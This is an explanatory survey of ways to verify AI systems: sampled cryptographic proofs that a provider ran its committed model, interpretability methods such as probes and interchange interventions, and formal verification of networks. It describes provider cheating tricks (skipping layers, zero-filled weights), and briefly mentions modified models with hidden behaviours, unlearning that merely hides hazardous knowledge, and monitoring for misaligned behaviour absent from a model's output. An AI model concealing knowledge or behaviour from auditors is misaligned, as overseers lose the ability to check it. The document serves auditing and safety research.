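Suppose the reference result for one number is 2.000 and the tolerance is 0.010. A recorded value of 2.008 passes, and 2.300 fails. The proof calculates each block's tolerance from its actual inputs, because no fixed tolerance suits every case. Each reference calculation starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from block to block. The provider can't invent a block's inputs, because the proof requires them to be the recorded outputs of earlier blocks.

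In tests on the language model Qwen3-0.6B, Song simulated a provider that had compressed the weights to 8 bits. The largest error in a faulty block was typically 55 to 312 times the tolerance. Honest runs on five other models produced no false alarms in about 1.85 million blocks. But a default setting in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, pushed 2,268 of 3,024 rows in two types of operation out of tolerance, so an honest provider using that setting would fail the check. Such failures are also a privacy problem, because whether a run stays within tolerance depends on hidden activations.

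The tests also showed that a provider could cheat by skipping half the layers and recording zeros as their inputs. Any weights multiplied by zero give zero, so nearly every check would pass. This saved 38% of the computation, while only 0.01% of the work looked bad. The revised design also checks the blocks that supplied a sampled block's inputs, and counts the sampled work as bad if any of them fails.

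### How many samples are enough

If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k independent random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. With half the work bad, ten samples all miss it about one time in a thousand. That would be enough if the provider had only one attempt, but it can change its commitment slightly and draw new samples, as in the attack on Lim and Yong's method. With Q attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most Q × (1 − σ)^k.

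Song allows for 2^64 attempts, about 18 billion billion, over the lifetime of the service. The target is a total risk of at most 2^-40, about one in a trillion. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, the bound is

2^64 × 0.5^105 = 2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41.

With 104 samples it would be exactly 2^-40, which would leave no room for other errors in the proof system.

FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation for the prompt, the computation for the generated text, and the token choices. A provider could cheat more easily if there were a single pool. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, generating the reply accounts for about 5% of the computation, so a provider could use a model that needs less computation for the whole reply and stay far below the 50% threshold.

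A stricter threshold requires more samples, and the cost of proving rises roughly in proportion:

| Threshold σ | Samples per pool | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 |

In a mode that requires less computation, the customer or an auditor supplies a random number after the provider has committed to the run. This makes retries harder, so Song allows for only 2^30 attempts and accepts a risk of 2^-20, about one in a million. Each pool then needs 51 samples, or 153 in total.

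### Proving times and open questions

Song ran the complete procedure on two small models. The first run in the table used a consumer GPU and the others a larger professional one, so the times aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Samples | Total time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | 3,878 s | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | 570 s | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 273 s | 7.2 s |

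The first run took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply, and the second about 100 times. Sampling therefore hasn't yet reduced the overhead below that of the full proofs of Sable and FlashProve, although the models and hardware differ. The number of samples doesn't grow with the model, so the ratio may improve for larger models. However, the run on Qwen3-4B used too few samples to give real security. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model took 1.5 seconds, but it covered only one component, exposed some weights and didn't connect the computation to the reply. Song suggests proving a random 1% of replies to keep the amount of computation manageable.

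Song labels each claim as a definition, a proof, a measurement, an estimate, an assumption or an open question, and has checked some of the proofs in Lean. Song assumes that a hash function used inside the proof behaves like an ideal one. The faster version, which produced the second and third results in the table, also relies on an unproved assumption about how it tests the committed data. Song also assumes that GPU kernels stay within their stated tolerances. Exceeding those tolerances would make honest proofs fail but would not let dishonest ones pass.

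Song has not yet completed a proof that the faster version reveals nothing, or formally connected the program that builds the equations to the version checked in Lean. The system also can't yet hide every difference between model architectures or prove full replies from models with 30 billion parameters or more.

### What a valid proof leaves out

The formal guarantee applies only when the bad share of a pool reaches the threshold, though smaller deviations may still be detected. If 20% of a pool is bad, 105 samples all miss the bad part with probability 0.8^105, or about 1 in 15 billion. But a provider with 2^64 attempts could expect to find a set of samples that misses it, so a customer who cares about such deviations needs a lower threshold.

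Song estimates that, at 32,768 tokens, a provider who knew which earlier tokens mattered least could skip 52–55% of the computation and stay within the rounding tolerance. Recording one more number per attention step lowers this to 33–37%. These are upper limits, since a real provider would have to guess which tokens to skip.

A proof also can't show that the committed model is good. Song cites an attack in which a provider commits to weights that are mostly zeros, so that a model with a large parameter count does little computation. Customers need separate evidence of quality, such as benchmark results with proofs that refer to the same commitment.

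Like a replay, the proof verifies the computation, not the truth of its inputs or outputs. It won't detect a false share price from a search tool, and if the committed model wrongly answers that 17 × 24 = 398, the provider can still produce a valid proof that the model gave that answer.

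## What a model's internal activations can be shown to represent

Replay and cryptographic proofs can establish which numbers a model computed, but not what those numbers represent. An auditor might want to know what a model represented at a particular point in its computation. If the model rejected a loan application, for example, the auditor might ask whether it had represented the applicant's nationality and whether the rejection depended on it.

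The weakest evidence that a model's activations represent X is that someone can read X out of them. The evidence is stronger if changing the activations changes the output, and stronger still if the output changes exactly as a stated algorithm predicts. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher proposes that its middle layer stores S = a + b and that later layers add c.

### Reading a value with a probe

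To test whether a network's middle layer contains information about a + b, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records that layer's activations and trains a probe to predict a + b from them. If the probe predicts correctly on new inputs, the layer contains enough information to work out a + b.

But the network may not have computed a + b. If the layer only holds copies of a and b, the probe can add them itself. The choice of examples can also mislead, as with the apparent carry signal in *MIB*. If c was 3 in every example, the probe may be reading the total and subtracting 3. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a long debate over whether complex probes reveal what a network encodes or just memorise the answers.

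### Swapping a value between two runs

In an intervention, researchers overwrite activations and check whether the output changes, to test whether the network uses the information in them. If the output stays the same, the network either doesn't use those activations or has another copy of the information. A changed output shows that the activations matter, but it is only weak evidence of what they represent, because damaging almost any working part of the network changes the output.

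It is more informative to insert a value that the network itself produced for another input, and to predict the result beforehand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this an interchange intervention. For the adding network, it has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). According to the proposed algorithm, S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and save the activations that supposedly hold S, which should now be 9.
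3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace those activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. S is now 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 12.

An output of 12 rules out some, but not all, of the other accounts of what the activations represent. The table shows what each account predicts for this swap and for a swap with a different source.

| What the activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (10, 20, 40) |
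|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 15 |
| a + b | 12 | 33 |
| a + c | 12 | 52 |
| b + c | 12 | 61 |
| The total | 15 | 70 |

Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping in any two of them adds 6 to the total. The first swap therefore can't show which two numbers the network added, but the second can.

Researchers run many such swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If 940 of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 94%. How strongly this supports the algorithm depends on how accurate guessing would be and how well other algorithms predict the outputs for the same swaps.

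### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

These tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory Geiger and colleagues developed to define when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network rather than a plausible but untested story. They hold such claims to a high standard because researchers can precisely measure and change every number in a network, which they can't do with a brain or an economy.

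The definition uses a function, τ, that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two conditions hold. First, every state of the algorithm must be the translation of some state of the network. Second, changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. In practice, researchers usually test only changes that some input could produce, as in the swap above.

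In the simplest case, a network keeps each variable in its own group of neurons, the units that each compute one number. But a network may spread a variable over neurons that also carry other information. Suppose that neuron 1 in the adding network holds S + 2c, neuron 2 holds c, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first to get the total. The neurons then hold 9 and 3 for the input (1, 2, 3), and 21 and 6 for (4, 5, 6). If the researcher replaces neuron 1's value in the first run with its value from the second, the output is 21 − 3 = 18. Replacing S alone would give 9 + 3 = 12, so the result looks like evidence against the claim that the network stores S.

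An alignment map solves this problem by rewriting the activations in new coordinates. It must be reversible so that the researcher can swap values in the new coordinates and then convert back. Here, a suitable map uses the coordinates (S, c), where S = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2 and c = neuron 2. It gives (3, 3) for the first run and (9, 6) for the second. Replacing the first run's S with the second's gives (9, 3), which converts back to neuron values of 15 and 3. The output is 15 − 3 = 12, which matches the algorithm's prediction.

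Researchers don't know the right map in advance, so they train one using a method called distributed alignment search. They choose a layer and the number of coordinates that will hold each variable, adjust the map until the swaps give the predicted outputs, and then measure the accuracy on new examples. The method originally used linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations, as in the example.

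### Any network can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
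3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable in practice, although the third can fail in theory. Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. The second assumption allows the map to identify the inputs from the activations, and the third allows it to convert each swapped state into activations that lead to the required output. In the adding network, the map could turn the combination of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) into activations that produce 12, even if the network never computed 9.

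The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, with no guarantee that training on limited data would find it. They therefore tested how close trained maps come, using a small network that takes four vectors and decides whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With linear maps, the network's match to an algorithm that checks both pairs became much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores the two comparisons there in a simple form. The match was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so where the variables appeared to be stored depended on the type of map.

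They then applied the most complex maps to networks with random weights. The best of five attempts had an interchange intervention accuracy above 80%. Guessing would score about 50% if both answers were equally common. An untrained network can't do the task, so the map must have supplied much of the computation.

In one task for language models, the model reads a short text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango. The text breaks off just before it names the person to whom Kristi gives the mango, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although the two smallest models can't do the task even after training.

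In practice, the maps failed to match one algorithm for the vector task, which starts by copying the first vector. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think the non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

### What justifies a restriction

The experiments also support the reply that only simple maps should be allowed. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. So a linear map can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't.

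The case for restricting the search to linear maps rests on the assumption, shared by many researchers, that networks encode information linearly. This is plausible because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can readily use information in that form. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If so, a search with linear maps can miss something the network represents, and an auditor shouldn't treat a failed search as proof of absence. Allowing complex maps doesn't solve the problem, because they can find anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

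Researchers who use probes faced the same problem and tried several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say they never settled the matter. Testing on examples not seen in training isn't enough either, because the maps for random networks scored well on those.

A useful control is to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard statistical analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found brain activity that seemed to predict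 the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation of a network against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

An auditor could then claim, for example, that a linear map recovers S from layer 2 activations with 94% accuracy on a given set of inputs, compared with 55% for an untrained copy of the network. This claim is weaker than "the network stores S", but another auditor can check it.

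### When several explanations fit

Even a restricted search can find more than one good explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and others showing that many algorithms can align with the same network. More varied swaps can rule out some of these algorithms, as the source (10, 20, 40) did, but the auditor has to think of the alternatives first.

Researchers also try to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and a network with redundant parts can have several circuits for the same task. Suppose the adding network computes S = a + b in two places and the next layer uses the larger value. Removing either copy leaves the answer unchanged for positive numbers, so each copy looks sufficient but not necessary. Moving the 9 from (4, 5, 6) into one copy during the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 12, as predicted. The reverse swap puts a 3 into one copy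 during the run on (4, 5, 6), but the other copy still holds 9, so the output stays at 15 instead of falling to 9. Someone who tried only the first swap would conclude that the network has a single copy of S.

### Are individual neurons readable?

The strictest alignment map leaves the activations unchanged and matches each variable to its own set of neurons. An auditor who could rely on it wouldn't have to justify a trained map, but it generally gave the worst match in the vector task. For years, most researchers thought individual neurons in large models were too hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained second models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate these mixed activations into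 a larger set of features.

Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron's positive and negative activations can do different work, so Cammarata treats them as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable.

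Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are responding to things that are connected. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. A neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which seems unrelated to "iy" unless you know about the intermediate step.

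The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it, and on what counts as one job. That leaves room for judgement, because someone who has already seen the examples can find something they share and count two jobs as one. A description is more convincing if it predicts examples that its author hasn't seen.

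Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B match what the neurons do. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, since the word "Colorado" is enough to pick out most passages about Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what the neurons do when they fire strongly. They also say that some neurons really do have several unrelated functions.

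In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, instead of what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

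A single neuron can respond to unrelated subjects, so it doesn't necessarily have one job. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of what makes it fire didn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap interpreted these outputs with the J-lens, which uses average effects to estimate which words an internal vector makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy measurements at some positions in the text can corrupt that average, and offer an improved version of the lens. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and these interventions are better evidence than the J-lens readings alone.

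### How many neurons an answer needs

Readable neurons are most useful if only a few matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model selected for each token, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in error within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of standard models, though by much less in some.

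Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, although software could search them. The neurons also combine to produce an answer, so someone could know the main function of most neurons and still be unable to explain most answers. This may be why estimates of progress differ so much. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *Causal Abstraction*, called it little more than a hunch. Later experiments by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap make it more than a hunch, at least for the open models they studied.

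### What readable neurons would change for an auditor

If the findings hold up, auditors with access to a model's weights could start work sooner, because they wouldn't need to train a sparse autoencoder first. Two auditors could refer to the same neuron by its layer and number. They could also compare a model before and after further training, neuron by neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that such comparisons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in modified models. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead, and examining the neurons helped them see how it was hidden.

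Neurons did less well as detectors of harmful text, generally beating keyword search but usually doing worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A detector with a known error rate can still be useful for monitoring, even if nobody can fully explain the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of explaining whole networks and now gives priority to current safety work, such as monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that isn't stated in the model's output.

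Being able to interpret a neuron isn't enough to verify a claim about a particular answer. If the "John" neuron fires, an auditor has reason to think that the model is making the word "John" more likely, but not that it is representing the Gospel of John. In the loan application, an auditor who found a nationality neuron could intervene on it. The auditor would still have to replace the neuron's value with its value from another application and check whether the decision changed as predicted, while accounting for other neurons that carry the same information.

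Test results also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neuron descriptions on nonsense text, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on these cases, which are often the ones an auditor cares about most. Testing more samples would reduce that risk, but guaranteeing that a description holds for every input in a given set requires a proof from the model's weights.

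## Proving how a network behaves from its weights

Random testing can miss thousands of errors. Suppose a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. If an auditor draws 10,000 of them at random and the network gets every one right, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.03%. The network could still get about 5,000 inputs wrong, and those errors could all involve the same number.

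A proof from the weights would give a bound that holds for all 16.8 million inputs. It can also cover a continuous set, which nobody could test in full, such as all images that differ from a given photo by at most 1/255 in each colour value.

### Propagating bounds and splitting cases

A neural network verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. Most verifiers calculate limits on the network's values, layer by layer. An example is a network with two ReLU neurons and one input, x, between −2 and 2. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

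h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

The claim is that the output y never exceeds 2.1. A verifier could try three methods, each more precise than the last:

1. **Intervals.** Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₁ lies between 0 and 3. Since x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. So y is at most 3 − 0 = 3. This doesn't prove the claim, because it combines the value of h₁ at x = 2 with a value of h₂ that occurs only when x is at most 1.
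2. **Lines.** The verifier keeps track of how both neurons depend on x. Over this range, h₁ never rises above the line 0.75(x + 2), and h₂ never falls below the line 0.75(x − 1). Subtracting one from the other cancels x and leaves y ≤ 2.25, which is closer but still not enough.
3. **Cases.** If x is at least 1, both neurons are active and y = (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2. If x is below 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is below 2, so y is below 2. The output therefore never exceeds 2, which proves the claim.

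If the claim had been that y never exceeds 1.9, the verifier could have returned x = 1.5 as a counterexample.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons can produce as many as 2^50 cases, or about a million billion. Verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds as much as they can, and split only where the bounds are still too loose. If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown".

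### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results of an annual contest between verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the claim in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

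| Network | Parameters | Claim | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same label throughout a box around paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | As above | 160 of 200 |
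| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | Not stated | As above | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | As above | 123 of 200 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the older problems. The aircraft problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

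The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, so most neurons can vary only a little. The vision transformers have just two or three layers, but like language models they use attention, which multiplies varying quantities together and is harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The sentence classifier in the table comes closest to language, but it's a small network that reads the output of a language model, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

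Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a verifier that wrongly answered "proved" every time would probably have gone undetected. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT for ten results.

Auditors have to trust the verifier, and verifiers have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with each such verdict.

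Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. The organisers recomputed all counterexamples in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues warn that a result very close to a limit could still change in a different environment.

### What theory forbids

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioral property, such as "prints the password", that some programs have and others lack. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can verify an AI system.

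The reason is that such a procedure could also decide which programs finish. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints the password. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

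Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, and engineers regularly produce such proofs. It also doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights that reads a limited input and runs for a limited number of steps, because someone could in principle try every input. For a ReLU network, the question remains decidable even over a continuous set of inputs, because the network has finitely many patterns of active and inactive neurons, and its output is a linear function within each pattern. The theorem does apply to a checker that must handle every agent that can write and run programs without any limit on time or memory.

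For a fixed network, the obstacle is the amount of computation a proof can require. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. There may be a faster method than trying them all for a given network, but probably not one that is fast for every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a 2017 proof that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for all networks would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

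One of the competition's benchmarks shows the connection by encoding 3-SAT puzzles as networks. The goal in 3-SAT is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or C", holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron can represent "A or B or C" as ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if all three variables are false and 0 otherwise. More neurons rule out values between 0 and 1. Asking whether any input of 0s and 1s keeps all the clause neurons at 0 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

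The benchmark contains 100 such networks with up to 100 variables, and so up to 2^100 combinations of values. Four verifiers still solved every network. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and a verifier that is allowed to answer "unknown" sometimes can still do well on many others.

### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

Verifiers usually prove claims about small regions around particular inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether knowing how a network works could shorten a proof about its accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with one attention head, a component that sets how much weight each token gets and combines the tokens' information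 accordingly.

The models solve the task by giving larger numbers more attention and copying the numbers they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 63 gets about 40 times as much weight as 60. The last number can also affect the output without going through attention, but this effect is small.

Each proof has two parts. One is a computation that takes the model's weights and produces a number b. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any model with this architecture, b can't exceed the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

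| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Same, with further approximations | 2^21 | 0.610 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 models, and the operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two. Running a model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

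The proof with 2^25 operations is about 4 million times shorter. It relies on attention producing a weighted average. Take the sequence 5, 12, 63, 20. If neither 5 nor 12 can lead the model to a wrong answer when it is the only number besides 63 and 20, a mixture of the two can't either. So the proof only needs to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The computation also works out in advance how each number affects attention and output, which avoids running the whole model for each check.

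The guarantee drops to 0.953 because the proof counts a sequence as wrong if any related sequence fails in its least favourable order, even though the model may still get the original sequence right. For 16.8 million inputs, a bound of 0.953 guarantees about 16 million correct answers in total, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer for any particular input among the remaining 800,000.

With only 2^21 operations, the proof can't check every combination of three numbers. For example, it finds the most harm that any last number could do and assumes that much harm every time, rather than pairing each possible last number with each possible largest number. This cuts the number of operations by a factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee to 0.702.

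### Why unexplained parts must do their worst

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by removing everything the explanation leaves out. In these models, a number's position in the sequence has a small effect on attention. Setting that effect to zero left average accuracy at about 0.999, which is good evidence that position doesn't matter much. But the effect might still change the output on some input. A guarantee has to hold for that input too, so the proof must assume that every unexplained part takes its most harmful value. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

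The worst values may not be possible at the same time. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to the correct answer's score when a certain number is present, and another part subtracts 10 under the same condition, so the two always cancel. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately would treat the number as absent for the first part and present for the second, which would allow the score to fall by 10. The researchers reduce this error by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. Without this correction, the guarantee from the shorter proof would be 0.349 instead of 0.702.

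These errors also compound. Suppose an approximation leaves 1,000 errors, each of either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.3, but without proof that they cancel, the bound has to allow for a total of 10. Later layers can then multiply the excess. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single layer. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and they tried replacing each matrix with a simpler one. Each replacement caused a small error, but the provable bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

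They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why their errors cancel. If so, understanding the main mechanism better won't be enough to produce short, useful proofs for large models. Their models had one layer and lacked the larger processing blocks that follow attention in a normal language model.

The study also offers a way to grade explanations. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually higher for models that fitted the simplified description more closely. An explanation that amounts to a lookup table, like the unrestricted alignment maps that can match any algorithm to a network, wouldn't shorten a proof.

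### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can also try to prove a narrower claim, such as that a circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour on certain inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits in image models with two kinds of guarantee. The first fixes the rest of the network at chosen values and requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every image in a continuous region. The second fixes the image and lets the rest of the network take any values that images in the region could produce. To check either guarantee, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

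In their experiments, circuits chosen by testing on samples did much worse, and even tiny changes to the input could stop them from matching the network. But Tan, Maynard and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026).

Even "smallest circuit" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues describe a circuit that should output a bit, x₂, and does so by taking the exclusive or of three components, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so it looks minimal, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that works. Finding a circuit from which no single component can be removed may take a number of verifier runs proportional to the square of the network's size, and ruling out the removal of larger groups is even harder.

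In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) got a circuit with only three connections that decides whether the next token should be a single or double quotation mark. The model was about the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Somani first had to change it considerably, using simpler formulas for attention and for its neurons and removing a rescaling step that involves square roots and division. Somani then replaced selected attention heads with short programs that choose tokens by their identity and position, and retrained only the weights that carry those programs' results.

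A solver, a program that decides whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution, then confirmed four properties over 1,280 prompts:

- The circuit makes the same choice as a simple reference program on all 1,280.
- Changes that shouldn't matter to the choice don't affect it.
- Each of the three connections is necessary, since removing it changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the model's final internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

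One could check the first three by running the circuit on each prompt. The fourth covers infinitely many vectors, so it needs a proof, though a short one is enough. Let m be the correct mark's lead in logits over the other mark, and let wᵢ be the difference between the weights that the two logits give to the i-th number in the vector. If each number changes by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most ε × Σ|wᵢ|. The choice is therefore safe if

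m > ε × Σ|wᵢ|.

If the differences are 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2, their absolute values add up to 1.7, so changes of up to 0.01 can reduce the lead by at most 0.017. A lead of 0.05 would remain positive. In Somani's circuit, the least robust prompt could tolerate changes of up to 0.01515.

The proof applies to the rebuilt model, not Somani's original. It covers one choice between two tokens, and Somani reports that the circuit fails on a prompt outside the set of 1,280. The result may also be hard to repeat for other tasks. On the nearly identical task of choosing between square and curly closing brackets, the extracted circuit gave exact results only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

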